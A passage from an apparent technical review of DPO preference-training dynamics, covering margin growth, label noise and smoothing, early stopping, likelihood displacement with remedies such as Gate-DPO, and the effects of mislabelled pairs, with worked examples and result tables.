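This happens under the full DPO loss, including the reference model. At β = 0.1, the weight at a margin of 10 nats is still 0.27, so it has barely begun to slow training. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that probability moves toward strings made up only of the words that most distinguish y_w from y_l. The effect is strongest when the two completions are similar. A transformer doesn't have to behave this way, because it can make "cat" more probable after "the" without making it more probable everywhere. Still, the example shows that the weight alone can't rule out repetitive output, because it responds only to the margin.

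### Reward distillation as a remedy

Fisch and colleagues propose to bring back the separate reward model. They first fit one to the preferences, then train the policy to match its reward differences with the squared loss

( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) − βΔ )²

where Δ is now the margin of y_1 over y_2. If the reward model rates y_1 higher by 2, the policy's margin settles at 20 nats for β = 0.1. As in IPO, the update vanishes at a finite margin, but here the target differs from pair to pair.

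A "pessimistic" version adds a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which averages over the reference model's completions instead of the policy's. This penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of producing text that the reference model would write falls toward zero. Fisch and colleagues also use an ensemble of reward models in case a single one is wrong, and they test adding the penalty directly to DPO.

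The experiments used PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, trained to summarize Reddit posts. An "oracle" reward model relabelled the preferences and also served as the judge. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was usually the best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

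These results support distillation on biased data but provide less evidence about degenerate optima. DPO with only the pessimistic penalty also avoids infinite margins, yet it had no advantage over the distillation methods. DPO itself improved on the starting model at every level of length bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias, the ensemble method won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model, and DPO won 64.2%.

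Fisch and colleagues also find a flaw in IPO's fixed target. Suppose labellers prefer A to B and B to C, and the target margin is 5 nats. With these two pairs, IPO puts A 10 nats ahead of C. Adding the consistent judgment that A beats C reduces that lead to 6.7 nats, because IPO also pulls the new pair toward that same margin of 5.

### Finite margins under label noise

Disagreement among labels also gives DPO a finite resting point. Suppose labellers have swapped the completions in a fraction ε of comparable pairs, and the network cannot tell these pairs from the rest. All the pairs then share one margin Δ, measured in the true order. A correctly labelled pair pushes Δ up with weight σ(−βΔ), and a swapped pair pushes it down with weight σ(βΔ). Because the two weights add up to 1, the average push is

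(1 − ε) · σ(−βΔ) − ε · σ(βΔ) = σ(−βΔ) − ε

The margin stops growing when the weight on the correct pairs has fallen to ε, which happens at

Δ* = (1/β) · log( (1 − ε) / ε )

With β = 0.1 and a fraction ε = 5% of labels swapped, DPO's optimal margin in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' example, with p = 1 − ε, is about 29 nats. The same noise lowers IPO's target only slightly, from 5 to 4.5 nats.

The result holds only if the network cannot distinguish the swapped pairs from the others. In Fisch and colleagues' setting, every pair has its own parameters, so the policy can learn each wrong label separately and all the margins grow without limit. A large network trained for many passes over a small dataset may come close to this.

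Xu and colleagues tested the formula by swapping labels in their 500 mathematics pairs, with β = 0.1.

| Labels swapped | Predicted margin (nats) | Predicted with β/4.4 (nats) | Measured margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | unbounded | unbounded | 1,041 |
| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 |

The measured margins follow the predicted pattern but are about four times larger than predicted. To correct for this, Xu and colleagues replace β with β/4.4, a value they had fitted to training without swapped labels. But as derived, this correction changes only the speed of training, not the point at which the two pushes balance. Memorized labels might explain the larger margins.

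With 10% of labels swapped, the final margin was 44 nats on the full MATH training set, 41 on grade-school problems and 46 on programming tasks, compared with 160 to 465 nats without swapping. Even with the variation between seeds, drops this large suggest that label noise restrains DPO's margins. The formula predicts 22 nats in all three cases.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing builds this disagreement into the loss. Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed it for DPO in a 2023 note, and the resulting method is known as cDPO. Its loss on a pair is

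−(1 − ε) · log σ(βΔ) − ε · log σ(−βΔ)

with the weight σ(−βΔ) − ε. Every pair now counts partly as its own opposite, so memorizing individual labels no longer allows the margin to grow forever. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the loss has its minimum at 29 nats. Beyond that point the weight is negative, but it never falls below −0.05, so the pull back is much gentler than IPO's.

Xu and colleagues used a variant of SimPO to measure the effect of smoothing. They trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 5,000 steps on 60,000 pairs. Their formula predicts margins of 46, 29 and 14 nats for ε = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, but the final margins were 1,605, 832 and 341.

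Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between the predicted and measured margins to a much smaller effective β, but the units may also explain it. SimPO averages over tokens, so the predicted resting point is 29 nats per token. If the measured margins are totals for whole completions, 832 nats over 200 tokens is only about 4 nats per token, and training stopped well short of the resting point. Larger values of ε did give smaller margins, as predicted. But for the run without smoothing, they report only that the margin exceeded 500 nats and was still growing, so the experiment does not establish that smoothing made the margin settle.

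IPO and cDPO, whose losses are minimized at a finite margin, did not produce better models than DPO in one comparison on IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether a model followed the instructions. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Each preference method was run with five seeds.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1, 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
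| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| IPO | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| cDPO | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |

DPO scored about a point higher than the other two on each model. Xu and colleagues suggest that smoothing hurts here because the frozen reference model already bounds DPO's margins. This explanation contradicts their theorem that those margins are unbounded. Smoothing did raise SimPO's scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

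### Early stopping

In practice, though, a typical run ends after one or a few passes through the data, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit overfitting. Houliston and colleagues credit IPO with making early stopping unnecessary. Fisch and colleagues used a validation set to choose among models trained for 10,000 steps, or about five passes, and their DPO models still beat the starting model.

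A single pass can still produce very large margins. Xu and colleagues used batches of four, so their dataset sizes give the number of passes if each problem supplied one pair. All the runs below used β = 0.1.

| Training data | Passes | Final DPO margin (nats) | Weight at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 11,600 problems | 1 | 465 | 6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Grade-school mathematics, 7,000 | 1.7 | 257 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
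| Programming, 374 | 11 | 160 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MATH, 500 problems | 16 | 1,540 | 10⁻⁶⁷ |
| AIME, 30 problems | 400 | 15 | 0.18 |

The margin reached 465 nats in one pass over the largest dataset, about 20 times the margin at which the weight falls to 0.1. It reached only 15 nats in 400 passes over the AIME problems. Xu and colleagues link this to the difficulty of the problems, none of which the original model could solve. Counting passes is therefore a poor way to limit the margin, and trainers who want to limit it would do better to log it directly.

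It is less clear how large a margin is too large. Xu and colleagues write that accuracy peaks at margins of 10 to 30 nats and then declines, but they also found almost no correlation between margin and accuracy on AIME. Early stopping also has a drawback in the bag-of-words model, where similar pairs degrade sooner than distinct ones. Stopping early enough to protect the similar pairs leaves the distinct ones undertrained.

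Early stopping also limits the margin only relative to the current reference model. If trainers replace the reference model with the latest policy, every margin returns to zero and every weight to 1/2. Xu and colleagues did this every 200 steps with a DeepSeek model, and its best accuracy at ranking preference pairs rose from 50% to 73%. The shrinking weight had evidently limited useful learning, but each replacement also lets the policy move further from its starting model.

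## Why preferred completions can still lose probability

IPO, label smoothing and early stopping limit the size of the margin, but not how the probabilities of y_w and y_l change to produce it. One term of the DPO gradient pushes y_w up and the other pushes y_l down. Both terms move the same parameters, so each also changes the probability of the other completion, and y_w can become less probable as a result.

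Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log probabilities, and let c = β · σ(−βΔ) be the coefficient on the pair. A small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameters by ηc(g_w − g_l). As Mouiche and Bahi show in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), the log probabilities then change by approximately

y_w: ηc · ( ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l )

y_l: ηc · ( g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖² )

where ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient and g_w · g_l is the dot product, which grows as the two gradients become longer or more closely aligned. The preferred completion loses probability whenever g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so this happens only if g_l is longer than g_w and points in a similar direction. In that case y_l falls further than y_w, and the margin still grows.

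Suppose the model has only two parameters, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). The dot product is 2, and the squared lengths are 1 and 5. The log probability of y_w changes by −ηc and that of y_l by −3ηc, so the margin rises by 2ηc. Because c is always positive and multiplies both changes, y_w loses one nat for every three that y_l loses, whether the weight is 0.9 or 0.001.

### The same path at a different speed

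For a single pair, this holds for the whole of training as well as for one step. Take gradient flow, the idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under DPO the parameters follow

dθ/dt = c(t) · (g_w − g_l)

where g_w and g_l depend on the current parameters. Now measure training by a different clock, s, which runs at the rate c(t):

s(t) = ∫ c(u) du, from u = 0 to u = t

By the chain rule, dividing the first equation by ds/dt = c(t) gives

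dθ/ds = g_w − g_l

This is the equation for the unweighted objective. Both runs start from the reference model, and for smooth gradients the equation has only one solution from a given starting point. The DPO model at time t is therefore identical to the unweighted model at time s(t). Both models follow the same path, and the weight only changes how fast the DPO model moves along it.

Along this path the margin grows at the rate ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so we can compare the two runs at equal margins. In the two-logit calculation, DPO took about a thousand times as long as the fixed weight to reach a margin of 100 nats, but both arrive at the same model. In the bag-of-words example, every positive weight leads to the model that writes "cat cat cat". IPO follows the same path but stops at its target margin.

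The weight still offers some protection in practice, because training ends after a fixed number of steps, so a slower run stops earlier on the path. The argument is also exact only for plain gradient descent with very small steps. Adam and RMSProp rescale each parameter separately, so a change in the weight over time can also change the direction of the update.

With several pairs, the weight changes the optimization path by shifting influence from pairs with large margins to pairs with small ones. This helps if the updates that lower the probability of preferred completions come from large-margin pairs, and hurts if they come from small-margin pairs. There is some reason to worry about the second case, because when g_w and g_l nearly coincide, their difference is small, so the pair's own updates raise its margin slowly and its weight stays high for longer.

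### Tests on a single prompt

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of these falls and introduced the term likelihood displacement. It measures displacement by comparing the average log probability of the preferred completions at the start and end of training. The paper calls displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

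The simplest experiment by Razin and colleagues trains on a single prompt at a time with one-token answers, close to the setting of the same-path argument. Each prompt asks whether the model would make a certain statement. The researchers first fine-tuned three models for one pass over such prompts, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt with β = 0.1. They repeated this with up to ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs, with and without the initial fine-tuning.

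| Model | Preferred / dispreferred | With fine-tuning | Without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 |

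Among the fine-tuned models, the preferred answer's probability fell most strikingly for Llama-3-8B, from 0.99 to 0.03. This fall was harmless because the probability moved to "yes" in lower case and to versions with a leading space, which a tokenizer treats as different tokens. Falls are worrying when the two answers have similar meanings. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average in the first five steps. That rise was temporary, and by step 25 the probability of " no", with a leading space, had risen by 0.90.

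The falls in the table are measured from the peak probability reached during training. In four of the six fine-tuned cases, including all those with Gemma-2B, the preferred token was on average still more probable after 100 steps than at the start. Those runs therefore don't meet Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement, which compares the beginning with the end. They do show that a preferred answer's probability can rise and then fall while the loss keeps improving. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same pattern, with the log probability of y_w rising slowly and then declining while that of y_l fell throughout.

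The effect persisted when Razin and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" still fell from 0.88 to 0.01. The drops in the other cases were smaller, but the IPO runs used a tenth of the learning rate, so the models may have changed less during training.

### How "Yes" can gain when "No" is preferred

Razin and colleagues use the model's internal vectors to explain which tokens gain probability. A language model condenses the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z has its own vector W_z, the unembedding, and its logit is the dot product h · W_z. A DPO step on one-token answers moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, where W_w and W_l are the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points in that direction.

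In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of a word's vector measures how affirmative the word is and the second how plain it is. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Adding the difference between "No" and "Never", (1, 1), to h leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes much of the negative meaning they share, so "Yes", which has the opposite meaning, gains most.

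The full formula for one pair of one-token answers under gradient flow is

d/dt log π(y_w|x) = −ℓ′ · [ m − (1 − π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)) · W_w · W_l − Σ_z π(z|x) · W_z · (W_w − W_l) ]

where the sum runs over all other tokens and m is a quantity that is never negative. The term with W_w · W_l makes y_w fall when the two answers have similar vectors. The sum makes it fall when other probable tokens lie in the direction W_w − W_l.

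The factor −ℓ′ is minus the slope of the loss with respect to log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and for DPO it is the coefficient c. The theorem covers any differentiable convex loss that depends on this difference and initially decreases as the difference grows, including IPO and several other alternatives to DPO. The bracket is the same for all of these losses, so the choice of loss affects how fast y_w gains or loses probability at a given point, but not which of the two happens. The unweighted objective has a constant slope. Razin and colleagues' assumptions exclude it because its loss has no lower bound, but the derivation of the formula doesn't use that assumption.

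With many pairs, each other pair adds a term to the formula, multiplied by its own coefficient. A pair from another prompt can lower the probability of y_w by marking the same token as dispreferred. Even without this contradiction, it can lower that probability if its preferred token is already more likely than its dispreferred one after the current prompt. DPO's weights can make a difference here because they determine how strongly each other pair affects the probability of y_w.

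### A score for risky pairs

For longer completions, the theory adds the overlap between hidden embeddings. Let H_w be the sum of the embeddings the model computes at every position of y_w, and H_l the same for y_l. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This has the same form as the condition for y_w to fall in a single step, with embeddings in place of gradients. It takes much less compute because it requires only one forward pass and no gradients. The simplification is rough because CHES sets the coefficient of every product of embeddings to one. In the exact formula, each product has its own coefficient, and only about 69% of these were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined.

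They tested the CHES score on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model, they formed five subsets of 512 pairs around different percentiles of the score and ran DPO on each subset. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred completions gained probability in the low-scoring subsets and lost a lot in the highest-scoring one. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one completion into the other and the similarity of the final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

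Part of this success may come from length. Over 99% of the products between embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer y_l tends to raise the score. If every embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with a 100-token y_w and a 150-token y_l would have a CHES score of 5,000, and swapping the lengths would change it to −7,500. Razin and colleagues noticed that y_l was often the longer completion in high-scoring pairs, but they did not compare CHES with the difference in length alone. A longer completion also tends to have a longer gradient, so length could be a cause of displacement as well as a confounder.

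### Training on refusals that produced fewer refusals

The clearest harm appeared in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of about 450 unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the answers, and refusals counted as preferred. When both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred answer.

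After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and dispreferred answers were refusals, so most updates pushed down one refusal in favour of another. The log probability of the preferred refusals also dropped, and the models complied more often.

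The training set had only about 370 prompts, or 12 batches of 32. Of five learning rates, Razin and colleagues chose the largest for which the loss was lower at the end of training than at the start. A lower learning rate would probably have done less damage. They do not claim that displacement is usually harmful, and they note that DPO has often improved general instruction following.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but with larger shares the refusal rate fell again. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on either of these higher-scoring groups alone also reduced refusals.

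It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from selecting the right pairs. Five percent of the training set is about 18 pairs, which fit in a single batch, so one pass makes one update instead of twelve. A random sample of the same size would have been a useful control. The subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback don't have this problem and support the same conclusion about similarity.

Another comparison used existing refusals and compliant answers from SORRY-Bench, written by many different models and labelled by people. Each pair contained a preferred refusal and a compliant answer, and DPO on these pairs raised the refusals' log probability. The learning rate was a fifth of that in the main experiment, so this result, too, can't be attributed to the choice of pairs alone.

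### Rival explanations

Several other accounts of displacement preceded this theory or compete with it. y_w can lose probability only if the two gradients are aligned and g_l is the longer one, and most of these accounts address one of those two requirements.

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) attributed displacement to pairs whose completions differ by only a few edits. The two completions in such a pair have closely aligned gradients, and the words after a wrong token may be harder to predict than the same words after the right one, which would make g_l longer. Razin and colleagues accept that this happens in controlled settings, but in their tests on ordinary preference data, the number of edits did not predict displacement.

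Later work mostly supports the explanation that y_w loses probability when the model represents it as similar to y_l. *Stable Preference Optimization* proves that y_w can lose probability when it resembles y_l, and finds that the outcome also depends on the starting probabilities. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured the effect of one training step on a single pair. The step raised the probability of y_w and of lightly reworded versions of it, but left unrelated answers almost unchanged. By the same mechanism, lowering the probability of y_l would also lower that of a similar y_w, although y_w rose in this test.

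Mouiche and Bahi's results also suggest that the text of the pairs doesn't fully explain why y_w loses probability. They ran DPO on several models with the same data, Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The log probability of y_w fell by 11.9 nats in Pythia-410M, by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B and by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. The LLaMA model had barely trained, with a margin of 0.8 nats, but its drop was also smaller relative to the margin. For each nat of margin, y_w lost 0.82 nats in Pythia, 1.5 in Qwen and 0.07 in LLaMA.

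*From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) suggests that displacement results from the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. An identity gives this some support. Averaged over completions sampled from the reference model, log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which cannot be positive. If fine-tuning has made the reference model write text just like the preferred completions, those completions must lose log probability on average as soon as the policy changes. However, preferred completions are often better than what the reference model typically writes, so the identity need not hold for them. Results from the single-prompt tests are also mixed. Fine-tuning made the fall in the preferred completion's probability much larger in OLMo-1B, but in Gemma-2B the probability of "Yes" fell further without fine-tuning.

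When the model already assigns y_w a high probability and y_l a low one, g_l can easily be the longer of the two gradients. *InfoPO* (2025) attributes the preferred completion's loss of probability to such an imbalance, but overstates its size. It argues that the gradient of a log probability, which is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, becomes extremely large for y_l as its probability approaches zero. However, the derivative of a token's log probability with respect to its own logit never exceeds 1.

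### Squeezing

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) proposes that lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer moves probability to whatever output was already most likely. The paper calls this the squeezing effect.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a gradient step of size 1 lowers the log probability of the last one. The step reduces that token's logit by 1 minus its probability and raises each other token's logit by its own probability. The four probabilities become about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The top token gains about ten percentage points, most of which come from the second and third tokens, although the step did not target them.

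If the 20% token is y_w, this negative update alone would lower its probability. But DPO's full update in this example raises the logit of y_w by 1, lowers that of y_l by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, which increases the probability of y_w from 20% to 41%. Razin and colleagues prove that y_w can never lose probability in the setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed, with one-token answers and a fixed hidden embedding. Squeezing therefore can't explain the single-prompt results, which require the embedding to change.

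Squeezing may still matter for longer completions. After the point where the two completions first differ, the upward and downward pushes apply to different contexts, so they no longer offset each other exactly. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia run, the log probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9 nats, while that of y_w fell by 11.9 and that of y_l by 26.4. The log probability of unrelated text, such as scrambled words and answers to other questions, fell by 27.6. Squeezing would produce this pattern. A good model should give scrambled words a low probability, so the fall for unrelated text is not clearly a fault, though Mouiche and Bahi assume it is.

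### Changing the two terms separately

Since a shared weight can't change the path of a single pair, remedies for displacement have to change the balance between the two terms. If a is the coefficient on g_w and b is the coefficient on −g_l, the log probability of y_w rises only if a‖g_w‖² exceeds b(g_w · g_l). In the example with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), a must be more than twice b, but DPO always sets both equal to c.

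| Method | a, coefficient on g_w | b, coefficient on −g_l |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | c | c |
| Added likelihood term | c + λ | c |
| DPO-Positive | c(1 + λ) while y_w is below its reference value, otherwise c | c |
| DPO-Shift | c | c times a common factor below 1 |
| Bounded-DPO | c | c times a factor that vanishes with the probability of y_l |
| Gate-DPO | c | c times a gate between 0 and 1 |

In the last four methods, the change to the margin also changes c itself.

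The likelihood term −λ log π_θ(y_w|x) adds supervised fine-tuning on y_w to DPO. DPO's coefficient on the gradient of log π_θ(y_w|x) starts at 0.05 for β = 0.1 and shrinks as the margin grows, so even a small λ soon outweighs it. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for Llama and λ = 1 for Gemma. If their loss sums log probabilities over tokens, as their formula does, the added term's push on y_w started at 2 times the strength of DPO's for Llama and 20 times for Gemma. The term prevented the fall in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. It also trains the model to imitate y_w, which is undesirable if the preferred answers are weaker than what the model can already write, as in the Qwen3 pairs of Ettinger and colleagues.

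Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which pushes the probability of y_w up more strongly than DPO does, but only when that probability has fallen below its value under the reference model. For all other pairs, the gradient is the same as in DPO.

Bounded-DPO, by Cho and colleagues (2025), replaces the policy's probability of y_l in the loss with a mixture, λπ_θ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x). With u as the ratio of the policy's probability of y_l to the reference model's, the factor in b is

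λu / (λu + 1 − λ)

At λ = 0.5, the factor that scales the gradient on y_l starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.007 once the log probability of y_l has dropped by 5 nats. Lowering the probability of y_l can add at most −log(1 − λ) to the margin, which is 0.69 nats here. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the probability of y_w.

Mouiche and Bahi's own method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the change in the log probability of y_l by a gate that closes when the tokens in y_l become improbable. In one version the gate is σ(50(s − 0.1)), where s is the geometric mean of those token probabilities. It is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.02 at s = 0.02. Closing the gate also keeps the pair's shared weight from shrinking. If y_l has fallen by 20 nats, y_w has not moved and the gate is 0.1, the margin in the loss is 2 nats instead of 20. At β = 0.1 the weight is then 0.45 instead of 0.12,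 so the gradient still pushes y_w up strongly.

Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M, trained for five passes over 5,001 pairs of Anthropic's dialogues. The table gives changes in nats relative to the reference model. Cal-DPO adds squared penalties that, at β = 0.1, pull the log probability of y_w toward 5 nats above its reference value and that of y_l toward 5 nats below.

| Method | Margin | Change in y_w | Change in unrelated text |
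|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, average probability | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

With the gate, the log-probability of y_w rose slightly instead of falling by 11.9 nats, but the margin shrank by about 40%, to 8.5 nats. IPO reached the same margin with a drop of only 1 nat in the log-probability of y_w, although it has one coefficient for both terms. Most of the improvement over DPO may therefore come from stopping at a smaller margin. At equal margins, treating y_l separately added about 2 nats to the log-probability of y_w. Extra fine-tuning before DPO did not help, which is further evidence against insufficient fine-tuning as the cause.

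The size of the gains is uncertain. In a later comparison with the same model and amount of training, Mouiche and Bahi report a fall of 4.8 nats for DPO and a rise of 3.5 for the first version of the gate. The direction was consistent, and y_w gained under Gate-DPO in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The gate can weaken the training signal too much. In LLaMA-7B, after extra fine-tuning, the version based on the least likely tokens raised the log-probability of y_l by 2.2 nats.

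It is harder to tell whether the answers improved. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared the answers of gated and ungated models on 30 prompts, and the gated models won all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. The comparisons reuse the same prompts, so they are far from independent. Mouiche and Bahi also describe each result as the total of two runs without ties, which would make 60 judgments, but no whole number of wins out of 60 gives 52.0% or 68.7%.

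Other recent proposals also treat the two completions differently. *ACPO* (2026) scales down the term for y_l in models that handle images and text, by an amount that depends on the example's complexity. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other divergences, so the coefficient on each completion depends on how far that completion's own probability has moved. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues against discarding similar pairs, since they may still contain useful information. It searches for small parameter changes that both raise the probability of y_w and lower that of y_l, whereas increasing the margin does not require both.

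### Repetition after DPO

Mouiche and Bahi's samples also show degeneration with DPO's weight in place. The DPO-trained model repeated the invented word "Canariños" more than 20 times when asked about the culture of Ecuador, and wrote "flat" more than 50 times when asked to describe the sea from a beach. These outputs resemble the two Reddit summaries in the DPO paper, but they are weaker evidence of collapse because Mouiche and Bahi sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which makes loops more common than sampling at 1.0 does.

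The weights had shrunk by then but were not negligible. A pair with the average margin of 14.5 nats has a weight of 0.19. Mouiche and Bahi attribute the loops to the small scale of the experiment, not to either method. They show no samples from the model before preference training, so the 410-million-parameter model may already have repeated itself, and DPO may only have failed to fix this.

The gated models also looped frequently, even though their preferred completions had gained probability, so preventing displacement was not enough to prevent repetition. The repetition also doesn't show up in the win rates, because the judges had to choose the answer closer in meaning to a reference answer. In the comparison about the sea, for example, GPT-5.4 chose the reply that repeated "flat".

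## Mislabelled pairs and other choices of weight

DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to the recorded label, whether the mistake is in the policy's ranking or in the label. When the label is wrong, DPO pushes the policy strongly toward the worse answer.

### One flipped label among ten pairs

Consider ten similar pairs, one with its label flipped, at β = 0.1. For simplicity, suppose that the bracket in each pair's gradient stays fixed during training and that all the brackets have the same length. Suppose also that when an update on one correct pair raises its margin by 1 nat, it raises the margin of every other correct pair by half a nat. The same update lowers the flipped pair's margin by half a nat, because that pair lists its completions in the wrong order.

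Let A be the margin of each correct pair and F the margin of the flipped pair in its recorded order, with weights w_A and w_F. Up to a common factor, gradient flow gives

dA/dt = 5·w_A − 0.5·w_F

dF/dt = w_F − 4.5·w_A

The 5 is a correct pair's own push plus half a push from each of the eight others. Solving the equations numerically gives:

| Stage | A (nats) | F (nats) | w_A | w_F | Flipped pair's share of total weight |
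|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| F at its lowest | 17 | −9 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 33% |
| Share at its highest | 26 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 44% |

At first the nine correct pairs outweigh the flipped one, and the policy moves toward the better answer even on the mislabelled pair, which raises w_F while w_A falls. Once w_F exceeds 4.5 times w_A, F starts to rise and the policy learns the wrong label. The flipped pair's share later settles at about 41% as all ten weights shrink together.

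In this example, the flipped pair's share would stay at 10% under the unweighted objective. F would fall throughout, so the policy would never learn the wrong label. The shrinking weight slows collapse, but here it also makes the policy learn the wrong label.

If the network cannot distinguish the flipped pair from the others at all, the flipped pair's share of the gradient weight rises to 50%. Its gradient then cancels theirs, so label noise gives DPO a finite equilibrium.

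Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how well any method can detect such mistakes. If the true reward gap d between two answers is known, and their single label is equally likely to be correct or flipped, the best possible test of whether it is flipped errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 50% for a gap of 0 and 12% for a gap of 2. Finding every flipped label among n pairs requires gaps on the order of log n, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs. At a gap of 10, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that only one labeller in 22,000 would choose the worse answer, so a dataset with any closely matched answers will contain errors that nobody can identify from single labels.

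### Hard pairs in a shared network

Correctly labelled pairs can also interfere with one another. For DPO, the formula of Xu and colleagues for the margin of pair j in a dataset of N pairs is

dΔ_j/dt = (β/N) · Σ_i σ(−βΔ_i) · (v_j · v_i)

where v_i is the bracket of pair i. Late in training, most pairs have tiny weights, so the sum consists almost entirely of terms from the few pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Xu and colleagues call this gradient concentration. If the brackets of those hard pairs point against v_j, the margin of pair j falls, and its own weight is too small to resist.

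In the ten-pair example, the correct pairs' margins shrink only when w_F is more than ten times w_A, which never happens if all ten pairs train together. But if the flipped pair enters training after the others have reached a margin of 50 nats, its weight is at least 0.5, about 75 times theirs, and their margins start to shrink.

Xu and colleagues tested the theory with a variant of DPO that multiplies the term for y_l by a factor γ between 0 and 1, where γ = 1 is ordinary DPO. They prove that a higher γ concentrates the gradient faster once y_l becomes less probable than under the reference model, and they expected a higher γ to cause more collapses. They trained on 11,600 MATH problems for 3,000 steps and tracked the margins of 50 hard training examples. They defined a collapse as a margin rising above 100 nats and then falling back below that level. Accuracy in the table is the share of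 the 50 examples in which the policy gave the correct solution the higher log probability, averaged over seeds.

| γ | Collapses out of 50 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 47 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 97% |
| 0.6 | 34 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 45 | 91% |
| 0.75 | 42 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 43 | 88% |
| 1 (DPO) | 4 | 89% |

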